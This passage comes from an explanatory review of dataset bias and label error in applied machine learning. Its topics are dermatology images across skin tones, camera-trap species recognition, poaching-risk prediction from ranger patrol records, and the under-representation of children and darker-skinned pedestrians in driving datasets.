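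Gaps in the generator's training data also affect the images it produces. If its training images of eczema mostly show white skin, it may darken the picture but leave the redness unchanged, and a model trained on the result would learn the wrong sign of eczema. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review from October 2026, cites evidence that generators can under-represent dark skin and produce medically unreliable images.

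Synthetic images seem safer for tasks in which the right answer is known exactly. *DermDepth* (2026) presents software that reconstructs skin in three dimensions to measure lesions. Its developers tested it on rulers visible in DDI photographs, dividing the estimated area by the true area, so a ratio of 1 is perfect. For the existing model with the smallest gap between skin-tone groups, the ratio differed by 10.90 between the best and worst groups. Training on synthetic images with varied skin tones cut this difference to 1.70, and training on real data cut it to 1.02. Even then, the software was inaccurate, with estimated areas 1.39 to 2.41 times the true ones. These results concern measurement, and diagnosis is harder to simulate.

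Whatever images developers use for training, they still need to test on real ones. Good results on synthetic images, like a high AUC on simulated patients, are weak evidence that a model will work on real patients.

### Does lower prevalence excuse the gap?

Melanoma is rare in people with dark skin, so cases are hard to find, and a developer might argue that a dataset that reflects real patients should contain few of them. The rarity also means that a larger share of a model's melanoma alarms will be false in dark-skinned patients, as with any rare disease.

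But prevalence does not explain why a model misses a larger share of cancers on dark skin, because the detection rate is calculated only among people with cancer. In DDI, the light-skin and dark-skin groups had almost the same number of cancers, yet DeepDerm's detection rate was three times as high on light skin.

The lower rate of skin cancer on dark skin does not excuse failing to record skin type, or claiming that a model works for everyone after testing it on only one group. A developer who cannot find enough images of cancer on dark skin can say so and limit the product's approved use, though patients with dark skin would then go without it. The lower cancer rate also does not justify a shortage of images of eczema, scabies or fungal infections, which are common on dark skin. Some cancers, such as Kaposi sarcoma, affect people with dark skin more often, so a dataset that followed prevalence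 would include more images of them.

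## Recognising animals in camera-trap photographs

A single camera-trap survey can produce millions of photographs, more than anyone has time to label. Most show common animals or nothing at all, and the species that conservationists most want to find may appear in only a handful. Software that overlooks a threatened animal can leave its habitat unprotected, and false sightings can lead conservationists to spend money in the wrong place.

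### Thousands of pictures of one spot

Most of these photographs come from camera traps, which people fix to a tree or post for weeks or months. A sensor triggers the camera when a warm body moves past. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes the routine for cameras in the American Southwest. Each trigger produces a burst of one to five pictures, about a second apart. Wind or heat rising from the ground can also trigger the camera, which leaves empty frames. Once a month a biologist changes the batteries and memory card, and experts later sort the pictures by species.

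A camera trap stays in one place, so all its pictures have the same trees and rocks in the background, and pictures from one burst are nearly identical. A model learns little more from five frames of one coyote than from a single frame. Unlike ranger patrols, cameras keep recording when nobody is there, but they cover only the spots where someone chose to put them.

The North American Camera Trap Images (NACTI) dataset has extreme class imbalance. It contains 3.7 million pictures of 48 kinds of animal from five American sites, and more than half of the pictures (2,109,009) show domestic cows. Six kinds have fewer than 20 pictures each.

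Liu and Burghardt (2025) trained models on this dataset for *Long-tailed Species Recognition in the NACTI Wildlife Dataset*. They capped each kind at 100,000 pictures, which left 816,495, and split these at random, with 80% for training and 10% for testing. Their best model was right for 99.40% of the test pictures. But a random split can put frames from the same burst on both sides. If one frame of a three-frame burst lands in the test data, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data is

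1 − 0.2² = 96%

Liu and Burghardt acknowledge this problem. They also tested the model on a separate collection that shares nine species with NACTI, and its accuracy fell to 52.55%. The model recognised 88% of the coyotes but none of the 427 wild turkeys or 63 horses. The horses in its training pictures were often blurry or partly hidden, while the new pictures of horses included night scenes and unusual poses.

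### Familiar and new locations

Beery's team had already measured the effect of location in 2018. They used 57,868 pictures from 20 cameras in one region, so that the same species appeared throughout. They trained a model on pictures taken by ten of the cameras on even-numbered days, then tested it on pictures from the same ten cameras on odd-numbered days and on pictures from nine cameras not used in training.

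The model misidentified 19.06% of the animals at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. If bobcats often pass a particular fallen log, a model can learn to associate the log with bobcats. The log is then a shortcut, like the hospital's lettering on the chest X-rays, and doesn't help the model recognise bobcats at other cameras.

Cropping each picture to the animal removes most of the background. With cropping, the model's error rate fell to 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones, so it was still more than twice as high at new locations. A crop still includes a little background, and cameras also differ in angle, lighting and flash.

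Training on more pictures from the same ten cameras hardly improved accuracy at new locations. On pictures cropped to the animal, accuracy was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Beery and colleagues also estimated that a model needs 10,000 training pictures of a species to get the same error rate at new locations as it gets with 500 at familiar ones. They based that estimate on lines fitted to widely scattered points, so the factor of 20 is rough.

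Models that find an animal in a picture transferred to new cameras much more easily than models that name the species. When the researchers used the most confident frame of each burst, their detectors worked almost as well at new cameras as at familiar ones. Many current tools therefore use MegaDetector to find the animal and a second model to name the species from the cropped image. *To crop or not to crop* (Ahumada, Beery and colleagues, 2024) reports that this two-step approach improved its main score by around 25%, although accuracy still drops in ecosystems that did not supply training data.

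### A foundation model at 546 cameras

A foundation model trained on animals from all over the world might not need pictures from each new site. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of this idea. Its benchmark, StreamTrap, was built from 546 cameras in 17 public datasets. Each camera had more than 1,000 usable pictures spanning at least six months.

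BioCLIP 2 is a foundation model that can distinguish more than 800,000 species. Without any local training, its balanced accuracy, which counts each species equally, averaged 84.3% across the cameras. It was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at another 162.

Training the model further on labelled pictures from the site, the obvious remedy, can make it less accurate. Jeon's team tested this in time order, as a reserve would collect the pictures. They divided each camera's record into intervals of about 30 days, trained on everything up to one interval and tested on the next. On 20 cameras, chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracies, this ordinary retraining cut average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%. Accuracy fell on all 20 cameras, and on one it fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

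### Why local pictures can make a model worse

A camera trap photographs only the animals that pass it. At an average StreamTrap camera, the two most common species account for about 71% of the pictures, or about 4,500 between them, while the two rarest have about 49.

Suppose the first month's pictures show 900 deer, 100 foxes and no badgers. Training on them rewards the model for answering "deer" when a picture is unclear. It also lowers the score for "badger" on every picture, since that is never the right answer. The model could recognise badgers before this training, but afterwards it mislabels most of those that appear the next month.

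The seasons also change the vegetation and the mix of animals. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in the mix by adding up how much each species' share of the pictures differs between one interval and the next. The sum is 0 if the shares stay the same and 2 if the two intervals have no species in common. Two of their example cameras averaged 0.77 and 0.12.

The researchers also trained models on pictures from all of a camera's intervals at once, so the training data covered every season. At 214 of the 546 cameras, these models still did worse than BioCLIP 2 without local training, so seasonal change is not the whole explanation.

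### A more careful recipe

Jeon and colleagues recommend combining two existing techniques. The first, balanced softmax, changes how training converts the model's raw score s for each species into a probability:

p(y) = n_y e^(s_y) / Σ n_c e^(s_c)

Here n_y is the number of training pictures of species y, and the sum runs over all species c. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the counts. Suppose the training set has 900 pictures of deer and 100 of foxes, and a blurry picture could equally well be either. Ordinary training raises the deer's score until "deer" is nine times as probable. In the balanced version, the counts supply that factor of nine, so the two raw scores can stay equal. The counts are left out when the model is in use, so deer and fox come out equally probable for the blurry picture. A species with no training pictures, such as the badger, has n = 0 and drops out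 of the formula, so balanced training no longer lowers its score directly.

The other technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), preserves what the foundation model has already learned by freezing the original model and training only small sets of added numbers. In a test with training pictures from all intervals, ordinary retraining scored 85.9%, balanced softmax alone 85.1%, LoRA alone 86.0%, and the two techniques together 90.3%.

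In the time-ordered test on 20 cameras, the combination averaged 82.2% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the model without local training, and was more accurate at 15 of the 20. The eight cameras with the lowest starting accuracy all improved, by 6 to 27 percentage points, but four of the six with the highest got slightly or moderately worse. Local training is therefore worth trying mainly where the foundation model is inaccurate.

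Reserve staff can't easily tell in advance whether their cameras belong to that group, because the model's confidence is only moderately related to its accuracy. Jeon and colleagues tried two simple rules for deciding whether to retrain after each interval, and these were right 47 to 48% of the time, no better than chance. Staff would do better to label a sample of their own pictures and measure the accuracy directly.

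Further corrections may help. On 50 other cameras, raising the scores of species that were rare or absent in recent pictures lifted the average from 79.8% to 83.7%. Blending the retrained model with the original gave 83.2%. But the researchers chose the settings by looking at the test results, so a team that doesn't have those results in advance should expect smaller gains.

StreamTrap tests the models on equal numbers of pictures of each species, so the balanced scores also obscure a drawback of treating species as equally likely. If deer outnumber foxes nine to one in the field, a model that does this will find more of the foxes but will also label more deer as foxes.

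### The species left out of the score

To keep the scores stable, Jeon's team left out any species with fewer than ten pictures in an interval, though they acknowledge that rare species are often of the greatest ecological interest. They added the omitted species back to the test pictures for ten randomly chosen cameras. In a separate test, they did not give the model the list of species that live at the site, so it had to choose among 1,096 classes.

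| Balanced accuracy at ten cameras | Usual test | Rare species added | No list of local species |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, no local training | 82.5% | 73.1% | 37.8% |
| Recipe, trained on past intervals | 83.7% | 73.4% | 76.7% |
| Recipe, trained on all intervals | 88.3% | 66.8% | 86.1% |

The recipe's small lead over the original model almost disappears when rare species are included. The model trained on all intervals, which had the most local data, drops from best to worst. The researchers suspect that so much training on common animals weakens the foundation model's ability to recognise rare ones. Ten cameras are too few for a one-point difference to mean much, but a fall of more than 21 points is harder to dismiss.

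More months of recording may add only a few pictures of a rare animal, just as more driving adds few rare road situations. Nine pictures in an interval may also come from only two or three bursts, which are too few to train or test a model.

A list of local species helps a great deal and takes far less work than labelling thousands of pictures. It also prevents the model from naming an animal that nobody expected in the area.

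### SpeciesNet and its Australian versions

Google's SpeciesNet is one of the most widely used tools for identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. Birch and Morris (2026), who work at Google, report in *Where wild things roam* that it was trained on 65 million pictures to recognise 2,498 categories. On projects kept out of the training data, it found 99.4% of the pictures containing animals. It named a species 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were correct, so it gave a correct species name for about 78% of animals and a wrong one for about 5%.

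When Google's *SpeciesNet* cannot reliably identify an animal's species, it gives a broader label, such as "cat family". According to its documentation, the developers prefer this to a doubtful species name. Users can also enter a country, and the software then rejects species not known to live there.

In *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet*, Sharma and Zhao (2026) tried SpeciesNet on 13 Queensland pictures. For one picture, the top prediction was a large-antlered muntjac, an Asian deer, with a confidence of only 0.21. The final label was the order Artiodactyla, which includes deer and pigs. Sharma and Zhao advise having an expert check predictions with a confidence below about 0.9. They also warn that the country filter can reject a correct prediction when an animal has escaped or been introduced, which matters to anyone looking for invasive species.

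A model cannot name a species that is missing from its list. In *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (2025), researchers tested a general image model on 90 species without retraining it. It classified 62% of the pictures correctly overall but never recognised 26 of the species. The researchers attribute this to the model's fixed list of animals.

Many species live only in Australia, and SpeciesNet's original list lacked some of them, including the musky rat-kangaroo. Roland Kays, a researcher in North Carolina, says in Mongabay's *National platform launches in Australia to turn wildlife imagery into action* (2026) that much Australian data had been unavailable for global comparisons. The Wildlife Observatory of Australia (WildObs) now collects pictures from across the country and retrains models on them.

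For the rainforests of Queensland's Wet Tropics, WildObs had 2,184,664 labelled pictures of 121 species from 454 camera placements. The developers reduced these to about 30,000 pictures of the 15 most common classes, including cattle, dogs, people, the musky rat-kangaroo and the cassowary. WildObs Australia's *QLD WOB v1* reports that a retrained SpeciesNet did best, with an F1 score often above 95%. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of a model's labels for a species that are correct. The report does not state whether the test pictures came from separate cameras from those used for training, so the score may not apply to new sites.

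This first version shows that local training can add species a global model lacks, but it leaves out more than 100 of the region's rarer species. Google's June 2026 list of retrained models includes a Wet Tropics version with 121 Australian taxa, but gives no accuracy figures for it. The list also includes versions for Victoria, with 212 categories, and the Northern Territory, with 140.

Regional models elsewhere have performed well on outside data. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) describes a model for African wildlife whose average F1 across species was 0.991 on pictures from its own sources and 0.902 on 27,678 pictures from other datasets. Its accuracy was similar in desert, savanna and woodland, which suggests it does not depend on one kind of background. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 0.9 on outside data for a British model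 built in a similar way.

### Do the errors change ecologists' conclusions?

Ecologists rarely need every label to be right. They often want to estimate occupancy, the share of sites where a species lives, and one correctly labelled photograph can show that the species lives at a site. If a model recognises 70% of elephants and an elephant passes a camera on five separate occasions, the chance that the model misses it every time is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

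A 2026 study led by Daniel Thornton at Washington State University tested whether SpeciesNet could replace human labelling altogether. His team used pictures from Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and a reserve in Guatemala. Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* reports that conclusions about where animals live and what influences this matched those from expert labels in roughly 85 to 90% of cases. The software took a few days to do work that usually takes people six or seven months. One of Thornton's co-authors, Dan Morris, helped create SpeciesNet. The study covered only a small subset of the species that cameras may photograph, and very rare or easily confused animals remained a problem.

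In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026) tested how bad the training data could get before the conclusions changed. They trained models on pictures from 176 cameras in Kenya and 148 in Nepal, deliberately mislabelling or removing some of the training pictures. The number of species counted at each camera stayed close to the experts' count when 10% of the labels were wrong or half the pictures were missing.

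Conclusions about individual species were less reliable. The expert labels showed that nilgai, a large antelope with only 185 training pictures, were more widespread outside Nepal's protected areas, but none of the models reproduced this. In Kenya, Grant's gazelle and the elephant had almost the same number of training pictures, 543 and 549. The models correctly identified the elephant's response to human settlements but often found a false response for the gazelle, probably because they confused it with the much more common Thomson's gazelle. A few hundred training pictures may be enough for a species that is hard to confuse with another.

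These tests were also fairly easy. The training and test pictures came from the same cameras, and Bevan and colleagues analysed only species with at least 20 expert labels in the test data.

*Essential tools but overlooked bias* (Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI models and a group of volunteers with expert labels on 51,588 pictures. The models found more of the wild boar, badgers, and rabbits and hares than the volunteers did, but occupancy estimates based on the models' labels were generally more biased, especially for rarer species. In simulations, precision had the greatest influence on the accuracy of the estimates.

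A constructed example shows why. Suppose a survey covers 100 sites, a rare deer lives at five of them, and each site yields 500 pictures of a common deer that looks similar. The model mistakes one common deer in 1,000 for the rare one. If these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false record at a site is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Even though the model correctly identifies 99.9% of the common deer, about 37 of the 95 sites without the rare deer would appear to have it. Mistakes tend to occur together within a burst of photographs, so the real number would be lower, but it could still exceed the five sites that do have the rare deer.

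Current tools are good enough for many common, distinctive species, provided someone has checked them on local pictures. For a rare species, people can review every picture the software labels as that species, usually a small share of the total. This removes false records but does not find pictures of a rare deer that the software labelled as a common one.

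## Predicting poaching from ranger patrol records

Conservationists also use models, trained mainly on ranger patrol records, to predict where poachers will strike. Rangers record only what they notice on the routes they walk, so a model can wrongly rate a place as safe because nobody looked closely there.

Researchers have worked on one such system, PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security), since at least 2014. *AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) describes how one part of PAWS predicts the risk of poaching, another calculates how much patrolling each area should get, and a third plans routes over the terrain. Parks need to choose their patrols carefully because they have few rangers. At one point, 60 rangers patrolled almost 4,000 square kilometres of Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda.

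PAWS divides a park into cells of one kilometre by one kilometre. Each cell's features include its slope, land cover, animal density and the distance rangers have walked there. A cell's label for a given period is positive if rangers found snares or other signs of poaching, such as cartridges, and negative if they patrolled the cell and found none.

The number of positive labels varies widely between parks. The Murchison Falls dataset in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2020) had 18,254 records, of which 2,602 (14%) were positive. The dataset from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia had 43,269 records, of which only 155 (0.36%) were positive.

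### What an empty patrol proves

A positive label is almost always correct because rangers found a snare. A negative label may mean that there was no snare or that the rangers missed one. This is called one-sided label error because nearly all the errors are false negatives. It is also a form of label bias, since rangers miss more snares in areas they search less.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a cell contains snares, and that rangers who visit a cell with snares have a 30% chance of finding any. If r is the initial risk, p the chance of detection and n the number of empty visits, the remaining risk is

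r(1 − p)ⁿ / (r(1 − p)ⁿ + 1 − r)

After one patrol that finds no snares, this gives a probability of 0.14/0.94, or about 15%, that the cell contains them. After three such patrols, the probability is about 8%. Both cells get the same negative label, although the one patrolled once is almost twice as likely to contain snares.

The 30% is an assumption, but a field experiment in another Cambodian reserve suggests it is about right. For *Experimental estimation of snare detectability for robust threat monitoring* (2018), O'Kelly, Rowcliffe and colleagues had teams hide 115 harmless string snares and snare lines in 22 plots, each one kilometre square. Two other teams then searched each plot, walking about two kilometres. On average, a search found 20% of the snares, with 15% in mixed forest and 26% in evergreen forest. Rangers are more likely to find at least one snare in a cell that contains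 several, so the figure for a cell would be higher. But many of the searchers had hunted with snares themselves, so an ordinary patrol might find fewer.

Repeated searches that find nothing are also weaker evidence that an area has no snares than the formula implies. If the two searches had been independent, about five of the 115 snares would have been found by both teams and 64% by neither. The actual figures were 11 and 70%. Some snares are easier to see, so a second patrol tends to find the same ones as the first.

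### Discarding the least reliable labels

Early versions of PAWS were only partly successful at Queen Elizabeth National Park, also in Uganda. Perrault and colleagues attribute this to the small number of positives and to not accounting for missed snares. Gholami, Mc Carthy and colleagues (2018), in *Adversary models account for imperfect crime data*, addressed the missed snares by training several models, each on a different selection of the records.

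Suppose a park has 50 positive records and 950 negative ones. The developers could train three models, keeping a negative record only if rangers had walked far enough in the cell:

| Minimum patrol for a negative record | Positives | Negatives | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| 1 km | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| 3 km | 50 | 150 | 25% |

Every model is trained on all 50 positives, because a snare found on a short patrol is still evidence of poaching. The third model has the most reliable labels but few records to learn from, while the first has many records but more wrong labels. The method combines the models' predictions instead of relying on just one model. In *Stay Ahead of Poachers*, it raised the AUC by 0.10 on average.

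That is a large gain, but the test labels come from the same patrols. If a model correctly gives a cell a high risk and the rangers miss the snare, the test counts the prediction as a mistake. The AUC therefore measures how well a model predicts what rangers find, which is related to, but not the same as, where poachers go. Discarding negatives also makes poaching look more common than it is, so the scores are more reliable for ranking cells than for estimating the probability of poaching.

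*Stay Ahead of Poachers* also uses Gaussian processes, models that attach a measure of uncertainty to each prediction. They predict similar risks for cells with similar features. The uncertainty is small for a riverside cell that resembles hundreds of patrolled ones. For a remote hillside unlike anything rangers have visited, the prediction relies on a general starting assumption and the uncertainty is large. Two cells can therefore have the same predicted risk of 20% when only one of the predictions has much data behind it.

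A Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates flag missing data but do not correct wrong labels. A hundred short patrols that found nothing could lead the model to predict, with low uncertainty, that a dangerous area is safe. This is a good reason to combine it with the method that discards doubtful negatives, as PAWS does. The estimates also cannot flag a difference that nobody recorded, such as a new footpath used by poachers.

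### Field tests in Uganda and Cambodia

Rangers can check a prediction by patrolling the area. In the first test at Queen Elizabeth park, they patrolled two areas that the model predicted were hotspots but that they had rarely visited. They found three sets of snares in a month, more than in 91% of earlier months. This was encouraging, but the test covered only two areas and had no low-risk area for comparison.

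A larger test at the same park sent rangers to 27 areas, some with high predicted risk and some with low. Perrault and colleagues report that it lasted eight months, though a later account gives five. Rangers found ten times as many snares per kilometre in the high-risk areas. More careful searching there could hardly explain the whole difference. If snares were equally common in both kinds of area and rangers found 20% of those in the low-risk areas, as in the Cambodian experiment, finding every snare in the high-risk areas would produce only a fivefold difference.

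For the tests at Murchison Falls and Srepok, the researchers sorted little-patrolled areas into high, medium and low predicted risk without telling the rangers which was which. The blinding matters because people search harder where they expect to find something. If two areas had equal numbers of snares but rangers found 45% of them in one and 30% in the other, the first would appear to have 50% more snares. Perrault and colleagues report that these later tests in other protected areas confirmed that the model could identify hotspots.

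At Srepok, rangers removed about 1,000 snares, where they would usually have found 200 to 300. Each removal may have saved an animal, but it is unclear how many of the extra finds were due to PAWS, because the sanctuary had doubled its number of rangers since 2016 and poachers may also have set more snares than usual. Comparing high-risk and low-risk areas also doesn't establish whether PAWS is better than the rangers' own judgement. Testing that would require some patrols to follow the model while others, with the same staff and hours, followed the rangers' usual plans.

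Snare counts also don't show how the animals are faring. Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Using a crime prevention framework to evaluate tiger counter-poaching*, tracked both poaching attempts and animal numbers during a different programme in a Southeast Asian rainforest. Poaching attempts declined, key female tigers survived and bred, and the densities of leopards, sun bears, muntjac and wild boar stayed stable. Such data are stronger evidence than snare counts that a programme protects wildlife, but they take years to collect.

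### Modelling the search as well as the poachers

Discarding negatives loses information, since even a short patrol provides some evidence. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WildFlow, which keeps all the visits and separately estimates the chance that poaching took place in a cell that month and the chance that a particular patrol would have detected it. Ecologists use the same approach, called an occupancy model, when an animal may be present but unseen.

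Let r be the chance of poaching in the cell and p₁, p₂ and so on the chances of detection on each visit. The probability that every visit comes up empty is

(1 − r) + r(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

The first term covers a cell without poaching, and the second covers poaching that every patrol missed. If a patrol finds a snare, the first term drops out, because the model assumes that rangers never report poaching where there is none. Training adjusts r and p to make the whole set of patrol records as probable as possible.

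An empty visit then counts as evidence of low risk only to the extent that the patrol was likely to detect poaching. A hurried patrol with a 5% chance of detection would find nothing 99.0% of the time if the risk were 20%, and 99.5% of the time if the risk were 10%, so the result barely favours the lower risk. For a thorough patrol with a 90% chance of detection, the figures are 82% and 91%, so an empty visit is much better evidence that the risk is low.

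The calculation assumes that, when poaching is present, visits in the same month detect it independently. The Cambodian experiment casts doubt on this, because its second searches tended to find the same snares as the first. If that is also true of ordinary patrols, WildFlow will underestimate the chance of poaching in a cell after several visits that find nothing.

To predict poaching risk for the next month, WildFlow starts with a risk map from a simple linear model, adds random noise and then adjusts the map step by step, a technique called flow matching. The network that makes the adjustments links neighbouring cells, so heavy patrolling in one cell can change the predicted risk in the cells next to it. Because the starting map is already reasonable, the network has less to learn, which helps when there are few records.

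### Why more records may not help

Some parks have 20 years of patrol records, but Kong and colleagues train on at most the latest three years. Staffing, land use and the price of illegal wildlife products all change, and poachers change their behavior in response. Because of this distribution shift, old records are a poor guide to current risk.

It is hard to supplement one park's records with another's because parks differ in landscape, rangers and poachers' habits. When the PAWS team visited a conservation area in Belize, for example, they found no snaring. According to SMART, the organisation behind the widely used patrol software of the same name, the main problems there were illegal logging and poaching with guns. Even thousands of records of snares in Uganda would be of little use for predicting where those activities occur.

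### Simple models are hard to beat

Kong and colleagues compared WildFlow with six other models at two Ugandan parks. They used AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the trade-off between finding more positives and raising more false alarms. Random guessing scores roughly the share of positives in the data, which differs between parks, so scores can be compared only within a park.

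| Average AUPR | Murchison Falls, 2017–2021 | Queen Elizabeth, 2014–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| WildFlow | 0.411 | 0.205 |
| Graph neural network | 0.384 | 0.162 |
| Logistic regression | 0.367 | 0.186 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.349 | 0.167 |
| Diffusion model | 0.347 | 0.155 |
| Transformer | 0.343 | 0.164 |
| Gaussian process | 0.342 | 0.161 |

Logistic regression, which just adds up weighted features, came second at Queen Elizabeth park. It beat the Gaussian process and four deep-learning models, including a transformer, the type of network used in chatbots. The researchers think the more complex models fitted accidental patterns in the small, noisy datasets. In March 2025, much the same group had written in *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* that diffusion models overcome the limitations of Gaussian processes and linear models. That work used only past patrol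 effort as a feature and did not allow for missed snares. In the later study, which used more features and a small dataset, the diffusion model did worse than logistic regression at both parks.

On average, WildFlow led the next-best model by 7% at Murchison Falls and 10% at Queen Elizabeth, but in 2019 it scored 0.409 at Murchison Falls while the graph neural network scored 0.526. The averages cover only five years and three years, respectively, so chance could have affected them considerably.

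The detection part appears to matter more than the choice of model. All seven models in the table include one. When Kong and colleagues removed it from WildFlow, the average at Murchison Falls fell from 0.411 to 0.297, and WildFlow did worse in each of the five years than logistic regression with a detection part. A park with little computing power could therefore get most of the benefit by using logistic regression with a detection part.

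Some of that benefit may come from the detection part's use of how far rangers walked that month. Rangers find more when they walk further, and the test only measures whether they found anything, so a model with this information can score higher even if its estimate of the hidden risk is no better.

The test also covered only places with a history of poaching. For each month, the researchers picked the 20 cells with the highest recorded counts and added neighbouring cells to form groups of up to 25. The scores are therefore weak evidence of performance in the remote areas where patrols are rare and a good prediction would be most useful.

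### Do patrols stop poachers or move them?

By one estimate, rangers remove only about 10% of snares, so patrols must also deter poachers to protect many animals. Xu, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Game Theory on the Ground*, looked for signs of this deterrence in records from the two Ugandan parks between 2010 and 2016. Earlier studies had often mistaken the effect of searching less for deterrence. If rangers patrol a cell heavily one month and lightly the next, they will find fewer snares in the second month even if the poachers haven't changed their behaviour.

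Xu and colleagues therefore estimated the chance of finding poaching in a cell from how attractive it is to poachers, how much rangers are patrolling it now and how much they patrolled it before. More past patrolling was associated with less poaching in every version of the analysis, but the size of the effect varied a lot. One standard deviation more patrolling cut the odds of finding poaching later by 26% in the comparison of one year with the next, but by only 4% in the weakest result.

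Past finds of snares had an even larger effect in the yearly data, cutting the odds by about 40%. The researchers suggest that poachers seldom see a patrol but do notice a missing snare. Some of this drop would occur without deterrence, because if rangers find snares in a cell in only one year out of seven, they necessarily find none there the year after.

The same study found signs of displacement. Where rangers had found more poaching in the surrounding cells, the odds of later finding it in the cell itself were 47 to 75% higher. The researchers conclude that poachers moved to neighboring cells. But a temporary increase in poaching across the whole area, caused by higher meat prices for instance, would produce the same pattern. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an experiment in which the park randomly chose which areas got extra patrols.

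Park managers who lack such an experiment usually look at finds per unit of patrol effort. In *Detecting deterrence from patrol data* (2018), Dobson, Milner-Gulland and colleagues simulated poachers and patrols and showed that plotting this rate against effort can suggest deterrence where there is none or hide real deterrence. Plotting the change in the rate against the change in effort worked much better, as long as they knew roughly how quickly poachers respond. But their simulation treated the park as a single unit, so even the second method can't show whether poachers have moved within the park.

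### Known hotspots or unexplored ground

Sending every patrol to the places with the highest predicted risk removes the most snares now, if the predictions are right. It also creates a feedback loop, because new data comes mainly from places already predicted to be high-risk. Poachers who move to a valley that rangers rarely visit could go unrecorded for years. The Indian patrollers who rejected a model's predictions had noticed a similar gap in its data.

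Patrol planners can use the uncertainty from a Gaussian process either to be cautious or to explore. Suppose cell A has a predicted risk of 30%, give or take 5 points, and cell B has 20%, give or take 20 points. A cautious planner subtracts the uncertainty and compares 25% with 0%, so A gets the patrol. A planner who wants to explore adds it and compares 35% with 40%, so B gets it. PAWS takes the cautious approach to make its patrol plans more robust.

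Rangers can explore some unfamiliar areas and still find snares almost as often. A hypothetical park might make 100 visits a month to known hotspots, with a 15% chance of finding snares on each. Moving ten of those visits to unfamiliar cells, with a 5% chance, would reduce the expected number of successful visits from 15 to 14 a month. Over a year, the park would gain data from 120 visits to these cells. Missing snares does more harm where a hotspot shelters the last few animals of a species, and a manager might reasonably decide against moving patrols away.

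Field tests in little-patrolled areas are also a way to explore. Kong and colleagues plan such pilot tests of WildFlow at Murchison Falls and at Cross River National Park in Nigeria. Rangers will again not know the predicted risk, and they will patrol high-, medium- and low-risk areas about equally.

### From risk maps to patrols

Even a good risk map has to fit the way rangers work. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reports that the PAWS team first tried to prescribe exact routes, but rangers at Srepok rarely kept to a single path. They followed clues such as trampled grass and often camped out for several nights, so the team decided to include good campsites with running water in its recommendations. Measuring patrols in kilometres also misses how well rangers follow such clues, which can differ greatly between patrols of equal length.

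The developers distributed PAWS through the SMART software, which more than 800 protected areas had adopted by 2020. The risk maps were ready before the route planning, and SMART 7 included a test version of PAWS. Kong and colleagues intend to add WildFlow to SMART too if the pilots succeed, but they may need to change that plan. According to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026), the two platforms are building a joint replacement that is due to start rolling out gradually before the end of 2026, and SMART will eventually be phased out.

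## Detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians from cars

Camera cars, like ranger patrols, collect data only along the routes they take. Some public driving datasets still contain more than 100,000 labelled people. But if few of them are children, software trained on the data may be worse at detecting a child in the road, and this will barely lower its average score.

### How a pedestrian dataset is made

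A team mounts cameras on a car, drives it through traffic and selects frames from the recordings. Annotators, often people recruited online, draw a rectangle called a bounding box around each person. A detector trained on these images draws boxes on new images and gives each box a confidence score.

Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, compared widely used public datasets, including these four:

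| Dataset | Where the cars drove | Conditions | Labelled people |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (2012) | Karlsruhe, Germany, and nearby | Day, dry | 6,336 |
| CityPersons (2017) | 27 cities in three countries, mostly Germany | Day, dry | 23,089 |
| EuroCity Persons (2019) | 31 cities in 12 European countries | Day and night, dry and wet | 171,145 |
| BDD100K (2020) | Four areas of the United States | Day and night, dry and wet | 109,777 |

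KITTI is by far the most widely used dataset, although all its images come from one area in dry daylight. BDD100K has 17 times as many people, but all in the United States. Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled more than 90,000 people in six datasets by age, sex, skin tone and means of transport. They found that children and wheelchair users were "extremely underrepresented".

Annotators also leave some people out. In KITTI, they marked some areas with unlabelled objects as "don't care" regions, and the guidelines set a minimum box height of 25 pixels. A limit like this excludes children at shorter distances than adults, because a person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. If an adult 1.7 metres tall falls below the limit at 50 metres, a child 1.1 metres tall does so at

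50 × 1.1 / 1.7 ≈ 32 metres

Between 32 and 50 metres, the adult gets a box and the child does not.

### The first test by skin tone

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) were the first to test whether detectors work equally well on pedestrians with lighter and darker skin. They asked online workers to sort people in BDD100K into Fitzpatrick skin types I–III and IV–VI. When people appeared small, even the same annotator gave inconsistent answers, so they kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels. A box 60 pixels wide and 170 high is just large enough, and it spans almost a quarter of the image's height. The results therefore apply only to people fairly close to the car.

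At least two of three workers agreed on the skin type of 3,513 people in the training images, 2,724 of them lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned. For the test, the researchers themselves labelled 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people in other images.

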